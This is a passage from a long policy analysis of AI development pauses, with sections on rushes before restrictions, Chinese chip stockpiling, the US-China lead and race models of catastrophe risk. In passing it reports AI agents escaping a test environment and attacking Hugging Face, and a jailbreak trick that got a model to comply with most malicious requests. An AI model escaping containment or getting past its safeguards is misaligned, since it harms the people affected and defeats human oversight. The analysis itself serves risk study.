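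It happens only if the tax rises fast enough. A constant tax slows extraction slightly. For a tax set as a percentage of the price, the timing of extraction stays the same when

growth rate of the tax = discount rate × (extraction cost ÷ price)

and any faster growth brings extraction forward. Sinn put the cost of producing oil at about 15% of its price in 2006. With a discount rate of 5%, the threshold is then 0.75% a year, so a tax of 20% would only have to rise above 20.15% the next year. Almost any plan to tighten a tax steadily would exceed that.

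Norman and Schlenker tested the idea in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (2024), using the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions. Oil futures prices fell on days in 2009 and 2010 when the bill's odds of passing rose on a prediction market. They estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2%. The bill failed, but they found that the debate alone raised consumption by 8 million tonnes, roughly one day of world consumption. So a proposal can do harm without becoming law, although the harm in this case was small.

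The comparison with AI is loose. Oil owners sell from a limited stock, so a barrel sold early cannot be sold later, but chip factories keep producing, and research does not run out when companies do it sooner. Oil sellers also rush to sell, which lowers the price, whereas with chips the buyers rush. If factories are already working at full capacity, a worldwide rush would mostly raise chip prices, though a single country or company could still get more chips by outbidding the others.

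### Landowners and fishing fleets

The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners from damaging the habitat of a protected species that lives on their land, but they may cut down trees before the species moves in. In North Carolina, this gave owners a reason to cut down old pines before red-cockaded woodpeckers could nest in them, because protecting one colony could cost $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber.

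Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied 1,199 forest plots that surveyors visited in 1984 and 1990. They compared plots with many and few woodpecker colonies nearby, adjusting for the age, value and type of the timber. The chance that an owner cut a 50-year-old stand between the surveys was 44.1% if there were no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% if there were 171. Owners near many woodpeckers also cut their trees about three years younger on average. They think a few owners probably cut decades early while most changed nothing.

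They estimate that owners cut an extra 5,090 to 15,144 acres, enough for 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies. The lower figure comes from a result that was not statistically significant, and even the higher one is less than 2% of the region's suitable private forest. They could not tell whether the Act had reduced habitat overall, because it also protected trees where the birds already lived.

These landowners didn't know when the restrictions would begin, because that depended on when a bird arrived. A specific proposal can cause a much bigger rush. In 1999, North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, and within a few months landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much as in a normal year, according to a newspaper report cited by Lueck and Michael. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) found that land development happened about a year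 earlier in an area where the government had published a map of protected habitat.

The clearest measurement of a rush before a restriction comes from Kiribati, a Pacific island nation that closed the waters around its Phoenix Islands to commercial fishing in January 2015. *The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) used satellite data to compare fishing there with fishing around Kiribati's other islands. The two followed the same trend until September 2013, when people began searching online for news of a closure. Fishing around the Phoenix Islands then rose by 130%, and the extra fishing before the closure equalled the amount the ban later prevented in a year and a half.

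The ban is permanent, and by about the middle of 2016 it had prevented as much fishing as the rush before it had added. If it had lasted only a year, it would have increased fishing overall. Short AI pauses would have the same problem if companies can speed up as much as the fishing fleets did.

### Why some rules cause no rush

A US law signed in November 1990 limited sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants starting in 1995, which gave mines four years to sell their dirtiest coal. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) found that coal prices fell by about 9%, as Sinn's theory predicts. But the plants that the limits would cover first did not burn more coal than comparable plants, and the coal they bought became slightly cleaner.

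Most of these plants had long-term contracts with mines, so they could not benefit much from the lower prices. Plants that bought more than 40% of their coal on the open market could, and they increased their purchases by about 14 to 17% compared with the other plants facing the first limits.

*Anticipatory Effects of Regulating the Commons* (Bruno and Hagerty, 2025) found no response to a California law that requires many districts to stop depleting their groundwater by the early 2040s. The study compared farmland on either side of the boundaries between districts facing larger and smaller cuts. Farmers facing larger cuts did not plant more orchards, drill more wells or use more water, and they did not start saving water either. They may have cared little about a limit 20 years away, or doubted that anyone would enforce it.

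Bruno and Hagerty also give theoretical reasons why a rush may not happen. If a resource is open to everyone, users already take as much as they profitably can and have no room to speed up. An expected limit makes long-lived investments less attractive, since a new orchard is worth less if the water will run out. Both arguments could apply to AI. The leading companies are already racing each other, and a data centre is a poor investment if a limit will soon leave it idle. The first argument is not decisive, though, because the fishing fleets in the Pacific were also competing and still managed to fish more.

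A rough calculation suggests that AI companies have less room to speed up before a limit than the fleets did. The estimates cited earlier put research and training at 60 to 73% of a company's compute. If so, a company that stopped serving customers completely could increase the compute for research and training by only 37 to 67%. If four times the compute doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, the company would progress 17 to 29% faster. With six months' notice, it would gain one to two months of extra progress before the limit began.

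That would weaken a one-year pause but not cancel it. The estimate ignores new chips, which would raise it, and the cost of losing every customer, which would make such a large shift unlikely. It also leaves out releases, which are much easier to rush than training. A company can release a finished model within days if it skips the remaining tests, so skipped testing may be the more serious danger.

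### Chinese orders before export controls

American export controls provide the best evidence of people acting before AI restrictions take effect. The United States restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later, and restricted a weaker chip, Nvidia's H20, in April 2025.

By August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Data Center Dynamics. About $1 billion was for delivery that year, including some 100,000 A800s, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first US export controls, and the other $4 billion was for delivery in 2024. The report linked the orders to fears of new restrictions. Nvidia replied that internet companies often order many months ahead, as quoted in The Sun.

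Orders for the H20 in early 2025 were larger. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of them in the first three months of the year, ahead of a possible ban. Nvidia's sales in China had averaged about $4.3 billion a quarter over the previous year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*. A Nikkei Asia report, relayed in GuruFocus' *Chinese Tech Giants Spent Billions on Nvidia Chips*, gave a lower figure for the orders of more than $12 billion for nearly a million chips. Wccftech's *Chinese Tech Giants Ordered More Than $12 Billion Of NVIDIA’s H20* noted that it was unclear whether Nvidia had delivered them all.

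The buyers' motive is also uncertain. According to Nikkei Asia, they wanted a year's supply before the rules took effect. Reuters, as The Standard noted, had attributed the surge in February to demand for chips to run the cheap models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Either motive would lead to large orders in the same months. Unused chips in warehouses would be better evidence of stockpiling than the size of the orders.

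Purchases of memory and chip-making equipment followed a similar pattern. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China that December. At ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print chips, China's share of machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, shortly before new Dutch export rules took full effect. ASML attributed the rise to other customers postponing deliveries, which let it fill older Chinese orders.

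A rush before the 2026 proposals is even harder to detect. Anthropic disclosed its $895 billion of spending commitments in November, after Amodei's first essay, but its rapid growth could explain them even if it expected no limit. The company also postponed its next pretraining run rather than rushing it.

### How long a stockpile lasts

Fortune (2025) cited estimates that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for around $12 billion, or about $12,000 each. At that price, $16 billion buys about 1.33 million chips. How long this supply lasts depends on what the buyers want to do with it. If they already have 3 million chips of mixed ages and each chip works for five years, they must replace 600,000 a year to keep the same number running.

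| What the buyers want | Chips needed in the first year | How long 1.33 million chips last |
|---|---|---|
| Replace worn-out chips | 0.6 million | 27 months |
| Keep buying at the 2024 rate | 1 million | 16 months |
| Buy at twice the 2024 rate | 2 million | 8 months |
| Double their total every six months | 9 million, before replacements | About 3 months |

If chips lasted only three years, the buyers would have to replace a million a year, and the stockpile would keep their total steady for 16 months instead of 27. When the stockpile ran out, they would still have 3 million working chips and would lose them gradually.

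A stockpile of this size can therefore cancel the effect of a short restriction for buyers who only want to maintain what they have, but it helps a company trying to keep up with the frontier much less. Without the restriction, buyers would probably still have made most of these purchases, but later. In that case, the stockpile delays the restriction's effect, but it adds risk compared with having no restriction only if the chips enable dangerous work sooner.

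### Ways to prevent a rush

One way to limit a rush to buy chips is to make a restriction take effect without notice. In October 2023, the US government published new chip export controls with a 30-day delay, then told Nvidia that they applied immediately. Chinese companies had ordered more than $5 billion of chips for 2024, according to Fortune (2023), so the change probably stopped many deliveries. But companies had already placed large orders that August because of rumours about new controls, and changing the start date cannot prevent buying that happens before the announcement.

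A regulator that gives no notice also cannot consult anyone beforehand. Marine reserves usually follow years of public meetings, scientific studies and objections from fishers, and this process warns the fleets. McDermott told Oceana Canada, in *Fishing pressure can surge before marine reserves are created, new study finds*, that just creating reserves faster was too simplistic an answer. An AI regulator that consulted nobody might define the forbidden training badly, or interrupt safety experiments that a few weeks' notice would have saved.

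Repeated surprise restrictions could themselves encourage stockpiling. In Sinn's model, resource owners who fear losing their property extract faster even if they expect no particular tax. If a government often restricted chips without warning, companies would have reason to keep a large reserve at all times.

A government could impose a temporary freeze first and consult while the freeze is in force. The Sanders–Casar bill works roughly this way, but Congress would have to debate the bill in public before passing it, which would give companies time to prepare.

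Another safeguard is to base each company's allowance on a date before anyone expected the rule. The sulphur dioxide programme, which the government proposed in 1989, based plants' allowances on the fuel they used from 1985 to 1987, so plants could not earn a larger allowance by burning more coal in response to the proposal. The size of the protected reserves in Plan A depends on each country's compute before the agreement, so they could reward countries for building quickly during the negotiations unless the agreement uses an earlier date.

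Early baselines work less well for AI because the industry changes so fast. If a company's compute doubles every six months, a baseline from two years ago would limit it to a sixteenth of what it has now, and a newer company might get nothing. An early baseline also does not discourage anyone from training a model before the rule starts.

Limits on chip use, such as a cap on training compute, avoid some of these problems because they apply to every chip, whenever the company bought it. Stockpiling therefore does not help a company exceed the cap. But enforcing a cap requires inspections inside data centres for as long as it lasts, whereas a limit on purchases mainly requires watching sales. Companies could also rush to train models on their stockpiled chips if the cap collapsed, and the cap would not affect models they had already trained unless it also restricted the use of those models.

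A government that limits chip purchases can count existing chips against each company's allowance. A company with a year's supply in storage would then get no new chips for a year, so it would gain little by stockpiling. This requires a reliable register of chips, and owners would have a reason to hide some before the count. It would also penalise companies that had bought early for ordinary business reasons. It would be of little use for export controls, because the United States cannot easily count chips already in China.

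Governments can also reduce the motive for rushing. Since 1995, American landowners who agree to protect the woodpeckers already on their land have been able to get a promise of no further restrictions if more arrive. Lueck and Michael expected this to reduce early cutting but not end it. An AI regulator could similarly promise not to give companies smaller allowances for holding back before a limit. Without such a promise, Anthropic could lose part of its share by postponing training. But the government would have to keep its promise even if it later found AI more dangerous than it had thought.

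## Development moving ahead in other countries

A country's restriction on AI development binds only the developers within its legal reach. Companies, researchers or data centres may move abroad, and foreign rivals already building advanced models may catch up. Governments need different remedies for relocation and catch-up, and the evidence for catch-up is much stronger than for relocation.

### Moving work abroad

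Chinese companies have shown how easily AI training can move to another country. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres, on American chips that US rules keep out of China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China. US export law doesn't prevent this because it covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Other chips reach China illegally. In one case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced chips.

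Alibaba and ByteDance moved only their computing, while the companies stayed in China. An American company would find it harder to escape a slowdown at home if the rule covered every model it trained, wherever the chips were. It would have to move its headquarters, and probably many of its staff, beyond the reach of American law. Leicht predicts that money and researchers would regroup abroad after a national ban. A rule that covered only data centres in the United States would be much easier to avoid, since a company could rent chips elsewhere.

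### When foreign progress adds risk

Foreign developers would make progress even without an American slowdown, so their progress alone does not show that slowing down does harm. Moving development abroad raises total risk only if rivals continue while the leader waits and can reach dangerous capabilities themselves. A rival that depends on copying, for example, will slow down sharply once it has matched a leader that has stopped. The rivals must also be less careful than the leader, or less able to protect their models from theft.

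Anthropic argues that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When US government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

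These figures concern disclosure and protection against misuse. They are weak evidence of how likely a developer is to lose control of its models, and the agents that escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were American. Anthropic also competes with the companies it criticises. Still, a large gap in basic safeguards is some reason to expect less care elsewhere.

### How large the American lead is

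The AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months in August 2026. China was once up to five years behind, according to the German broadcaster DW (2026). In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and found that it was about 8 months behind the frontier. Stronger Chinese models followed that summer, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, so the gap may have narrowed since.

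Chinese state media prefer to express the gap between the two countries' best models as a percentage. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, cited a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's annual AI Index. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3% in October and called it the lowest on record. These figures can be consistent with the estimates in months, because a few percentage points can represent many months of work when all the best models score close to the maximum on a test.

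Both kinds of measurement are less reliable when companies don't release their models. CAISI compared publicly available models, but in April Anthropic had given its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, so the real American lead may have been longer than 8 months. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are also starting to keep their best models private, which will make their progress harder to measure.

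The gap in computing power is much wider. Scott Alexander wrote in 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, that the United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China. Anthropic cites a more recent analysis forecasting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This comparison of two chip makers leaves out Google's chips and the American chips that Chinese companies already use.

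Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. The measured American lead in models is shorter, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference in other ways. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can produce with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States. The latter includes smuggled chips, espionage, researchers who return home, purchased training environments, help from American models, and distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They argue that the current gap matters less than what it would become if American companies slowed down.

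### What export controls have achieved

American controls on advanced chips have made compute scarce in China. Anthropic notes that executives at leading Chinese companies call this scarcity a main constraint on their models. China cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it cannot yet make enough high-bandwidth memory.

Chinese models have come much closer to American ones during the years of chip export controls, which shows that a shortage of chips was not enough to keep them years behind. The controls may still have slowed Chinese developers, who might have drawn level without them.

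Some people argue that a shortage of chips forces Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods. Astral Codex Ten replies that Chinese and American researchers already try as hard as they can, and that Chinese models use compute no more efficiently than American ones. Anthropic argues that finding better methods also takes compute. But if Barnett is right that rivals probably have enough chips for that research, chip controls limit the size of Chinese training runs more than they limit the discovery of better methods.

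Enforcement of chip export controls makes a large difference. Alexander cites IFP projections that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, but only 10 times as much if it continued at its usual rate. If the US government allowed large sales of advanced chips to China, the United States would add only about twice as much.

Anthropic believes the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening the controls and stopping distillation. Seth (2026) reported in July that the company was again pressing for tighter controls, in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. A longer lead would give American companies more room to slow down, though nothing would oblige them to do so.

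### How quickly a rival could catch up

If American development halted, the AI Futures Project estimates, China would need about a year to catch up, longer than its present lag of 4 to 8 months. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan explains the difference with an equation for the follower's progress:

dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The first part is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a and accelerates as the follower gets more compute and as its models become more useful for research, which φ represents. The second part is diffusion, the flow of methods and capabilities from the leader. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month and stops if the follower moves ahead.

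Suppose the leader halts with a 100-point lead, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month. The follower then takes about twelve months to catch up. It would take six at its initial rate of 16.6 points a month, but its progress slows because there is less left to copy each month. It gains about 69 points in the first six months and the remaining 31 in the next six.

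In Gan's full calibration, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan inferred the 81% by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's estimate that catching up would take a year and an assumed lead of six months. In a simpler version of the calculation, the share is 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

How quickly a follower catches up depends heavily on its own compute. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even if it copied nothing. In the main calibration, the follower's own research progresses only as fast as it would with 1.7% of the leader's compute.

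That is well below the tenth that Alexander's estimate gives China. In Gan's other cases, a follower with about 7% of the leader's compute catches up in 9.1 months, and one with about 18% catches up in 7.6 months. If China has a tenth of American compute and uses it equally well, it would therefore catch up 8 or 9 months into a complete American halt, rather than 12.

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for longer. It must move at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone, because diffusion disappears when the two are level. In the main calibration, the leader can do this by devoting 0.85% of its compute to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. The follower catches up only in month 47, as the leader finishes.

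If the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, the minimum rises to about 5% under the same equations. In the AI Futures Project's example, the minimum shares for customers and safety leave exactly 5% for capability work, although the group expects the safety research to help capabilities too. On these assumptions, that rule would give the United States little margin.

### Rules that make one country safer and the world less safe

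Gan also adds up the danger from both countries' AI. The leader follows the scenario described earlier. The follower races at full speed in every case and learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

A rule can lower the risk from the leader's AI and still raise the total risk when a follower is racing. Considered alone, the leader's AI has a 75% probability of causing a catastrophe. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers this to 65%, and making the leader use older models for its research lowers it to 68%. With a racing follower included, the total probability rises from 80% to 97% under the ceiling and to 87% under the older-models rule.

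| What the leader does | Catastrophe from the leader's AI | From the follower's AI | Total | Total if both countries must finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
| Uses 5% of compute for capabilities and 25% for safety | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 53% | 18% | 71% | 96% |
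| Uses only older models for research | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |
| Stays under a monthly risk ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |

The ceiling and the older-models rule do badly because they slow the leader late, when its models are most dangerous. The follower then has time to reach a similar level with less knowledge of how to make its models safe, so both have very dangerous models at once, which an early pause avoids.

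This is a problem for the AI Futures Project, which prefers a ceiling partly because it saves time for the later stages. The group acknowledges that if companies cannot prevent theft and distillation, slowing down earlier might be better because rivals would have only weaker models to copy.

The harm from late slowing depends on a strong assumption in the first four columns, that all danger ends when either country completes the scenario, for example because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. Delaying the leader then also delays that protection. The last column drops the assumption, so the follower remains dangerous until it finishes too. In that column, the ceiling no longer raises the total, which is 99% with or without it, and the older-models rule lowers the total slightly. But the early pause also loses most of its benefit.

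When both countries must finish, the follower's own safety matters most. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, the leader's 12-month pause would reduce the total risk from 94% to 62%. If the follower kept its slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the total risk would fall to 47%. The leader can therefore make its pause more valuable by publishing what it learns about safety, as long as the findings do not help capabilities much.

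### Why American leaders fear losing the lead

Amodei wants both a slower pace and a continued American lead, so his plan puts coordination among democratic countries before a global agreement. According to Qi, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not also slow down.

Anthropic's argument that the lead in AI matters is largely political. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and capable AI could do much of that work. It could also give the first country to build it a military advantage. Anthropic notes that a Chinese company with a model like Mythos Preview would have given the Chinese government first access to a powerful tool for finding and exploiting software flaws.

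The company also argues that if Chinese companies are only just behind, American companies will feel more pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. A comfortable lead would make caution easier. On this view, export controls and slowdowns support each other, because the controls give American companies time to slow down.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It is unclear how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. The same doubt applies to Gan's assumption that the first country to finish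 could protect the world.

President Trump argued for racing on 13 September, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He said the United States was leading China and could add safeguards without slowing down. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium the same day because "China will overlap us", and said the United States would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate. He wanted the companies to take the lead on safety.

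Neither man distinguished a moratorium from milder rules, although the two would affect the race very differently. Alexander's estimate in Astral Codex Ten covers milder rules, such as laws that make large developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic dangers. He assumed that testing would cost a company about $25 million, against $25 billion or more to train a future model. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise the cost to about 1% of the cost of training. He added another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits.

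A tenfold advantage in training compute would then shrink to about 9.8 times. If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, this would shorten the lead by three to six days. That is tiny compared with the effect of chip sales or smuggling, and it would still be small if the estimate were several times too low.

The calculation does not cover the slowdowns that companies and legislators proposed in 2026. A pause of several months could use up most of a 4-to-8-month lead. Alexander accepted that stronger rules might one day slow American AI substantially, and that this would matter more once China had solved its chip shortage. He thought China would likely do so in the 2030s.

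### How China has responded

Chinese officials and experts mostly treated the American proposals as an attempt to hold China back. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson responded in September by criticising fear-mongering and "vicious competition". Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst quoted by Qi, thought no American company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

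Qi points out that Amodei paired his call for a slower pace with demands for tighter controls on chips and action against Chinese distillation. That gave grounds for suspicion, since a proposal for both countries to slow down while the United States keeps its lead can easily look to Beijing like a proposal for China to stay behind.

Senior Chinese advisers again rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman published essays about the pace of AI development. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should determine the pace, and suggested strict safety requirements like those for aviation. Faisal (2026) relayed the remarks from the South China Morning Post in *China's AI Experts Reject US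 Calls to Slow Frontier Research*.

The advisers were open to some limits. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their design or change their own objectives, a concern that overlaps with American fears about AI that improves itself. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would break the limits they had set.

China's existing strategy may also make it less likely to race far ahead alone. In 2025 Alexander described that strategy as following closely behind American models while adopting AI faster in factories, robots and weapons. He thought most Chinese leaders did not believe in superintelligence. With this strategy, China would probably continue developing AI during an American pause, but it would have fewer new American methods to follow. Its leaders may have changed their minds about superintelligence since 2025, because AI now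 does much more of the research on its successors.

### Using the lead to slow down safely

The AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distill and fewer new methods to copy. In Gan's model, this slowing happens automatically as the gap closes. But if development stopped, followers would still have the models and methods they had already obtained, and they could keep distilling existing American models unless companies restricted access.

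Better protection can therefore add to the time a pause provides. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. If the leader uses the extra time to extend its pause, the total probability of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%, assuming again that the first country to finish ends the danger. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as tighter chip controls might, gives a catch-up time of 13.5 months and a 24% probability of catastrophe. Gan does not estimate what either measure would cost.

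Distillation may be the easiest channel to restrict, which is why tilmanr and Schaeffer single it out. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. Companies could share information about these accounts, and Congress could make clear that the practice is illegal. But determined users can open new accounts or buy outputs from someone else, and a company that earns most of its money by selling access cannot simply stop selling it.

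Theft of the models themselves is a greater danger. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to keep out a hostile state's spies. If they raced to build superhuman AI before improving their security, China might get the same system almost immediately. A company that slowed down and used the time to protect its models could have a longer lead over China when it mattered most.

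Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run partly to protect its models better, clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems, as Faisal reported. The number doesn't show how serious the problems were, or whether the repairs would stop a skilled foreign intelligence service.

The United States could also resume at full speed if China came too close. In one of Gan's cases, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower overtakes it, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6, because it has far more compute and the follower no longer has anyone to copy. Against a stronger follower, the leader would have to resume sooner. The United States would also need to know how good China's unreleased models were, and a rushed restart could bring back the dangers of rapid catch-up described earlier.

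A slowdown reduces risk most if China slows down too. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 27% after a joint 12-month pause, only slightly lower than the 29% if the leader pauses alone. But a joint pause can last longer without either country falling behind, and a 24-month joint pause lowers the probability to 7%. If both countries must finish before the danger ends, the probability is still 79%. A joint pause also depends on each side having time to respond if the other cheats.

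An American slowdown could encourage China to reciprocate by strengthening Chinese officials who already favour more caution. It would also give the United States practical experience with rules that an agreement could later adopt. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss safety concerns and share research at their September talks while they continued to compete.

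In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) doubts that China would accept any agreement that kept it permanently in second place. Salib suggests that the United States threaten trade restrictions to bring about a mutual slowdown. The threat might give China a reason to negotiate, but it could also confirm its suspicion that Americans want to contain it. China would find it easier to accept an offer that let it keep pace with the United States, but Amodei and Trump would find that offer harder to accept.

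## What happens when only the more careful companies stop

Unlike a legal restriction, which binds every company within a government's reach, a voluntary pause binds only the companies that choose it. Those are likely to be the ones that worry most about safety. Because of this selection effect, the companies that keep going may be less careful, on average, than the whole industry was before the pause. In the 2023 discussion of Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, one participant argued that a unilateral halt "differentially advantages the least responsible actors".

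### An example with three companies

Suppose three companies are each trying to build an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Company A leads and uses 20% of its compute for safety research. B is three months behind A and uses 10%, and C is six months behind A and uses 2%. A's AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, B's 20% and C's 40%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why people disagree about whether A should stop.

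| Who stops for good | Who finishes first | Catastrophe if only the first AI matters | Catastrophe if every company's AI adds danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A, in month 12 | 10% | 57% |
| A | B, in month 15 | 20% | 52% |
| A and B | C, in month 18 | 40% | 40% |

The third column assumes, like most of the two-country results described earlier, that the danger ends when the first developer finishes. A then doubles the risk by stopping. The last column assumes that each company's AI is an independent danger. A then lowers the risk by stopping, because this removes its own 10% risk and leaves the other two companies' risks unchanged. The remaining companies are less careful on average under both assumptions, but that raises the total risk only under the first.

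A could also stop temporarily. If it pauses for two months to work on safety, it finishes in month 14, still ahead of B. If A and B pause together, only C can overtake them, so A could wait almost six months and B almost three.

The example keeps the rivals' speed fixed. In practice, some of A's staff and customers might move to B and speed it up. But B would also have fewer new methods to copy from A, which would slow it down.

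### A race in which teams choose how safe to be

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which only the winner's AI matters. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The larger μ is, the more capability counts towards winning compared with skipping precautions.

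A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal:

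s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions. With e = 1 and μ = 2, two teams would be completely safe, while five would choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60% risk of disaster.

Information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. If everyone's capabilities are public, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, and it chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. With the same e and μ, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

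| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Lower enmity always reduces risk. If enmity (e) were 0.5, the risk with five teams that know no team's capability would fall from 60% to 20%.

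Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, but their model can also show what happens when one team withdraws. With three teams whose capabilities are public, the average risk is 53%. If the strongest team leaves, the risk stays at 53%, because the new leader is on average no further ahead of its closest rival than the old one was, and it also stays at 53% if the weakest team leaves. If the runner-up leaves, the risk falls to 19%, because the leader has a much bigger lead and can take more precautions.

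In this model, a pause by the leader does not reduce the risk, while a pause by its closest rival reduces it a lot. But all the teams weigh disaster against victory in the same way, so the model does not capture the effect of losing the more careful ones. If the leader were unusually careful, its departure would raise the risk.

### A race in which companies choose how fast to go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the single-company scenario described earlier to several competing companies. Each spends 5% of its compute on safety and decides how much to spend on capability research. Every company's AI adds danger, and a catastrophe from any of them destroys the value of all. Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. For example, a one-year lead over two equal rivals raises its chance from one in three to 55%.

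A company that slows down by a month usually lowers the cumulative hazard, but it earns its money later and may lose the prize. Under a rule that binds everyone, the prize still goes to one of them, so the month is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by at least the monthly discount rate, r, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A racing company would accept the delay only if it lowered the hazard by

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

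where N is the number of companies, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, this comes to 8.3% a month, 33 times as much. The first term is three times the discount rate because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The second term, which is the competition for the prize, supplies 7.5 of the 8.3 points.

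The three companies therefore each put 50% of their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would maximize their joint profits, each would put in only 0.06%, finish in 69 months and run a 6% risk. If only one company holds back, most of that benefit disappears.

| Capability share of the restrained company | Its rivals' response | Catastrophe if one company holds back | Catastrophe if the same limit binds all three |
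|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

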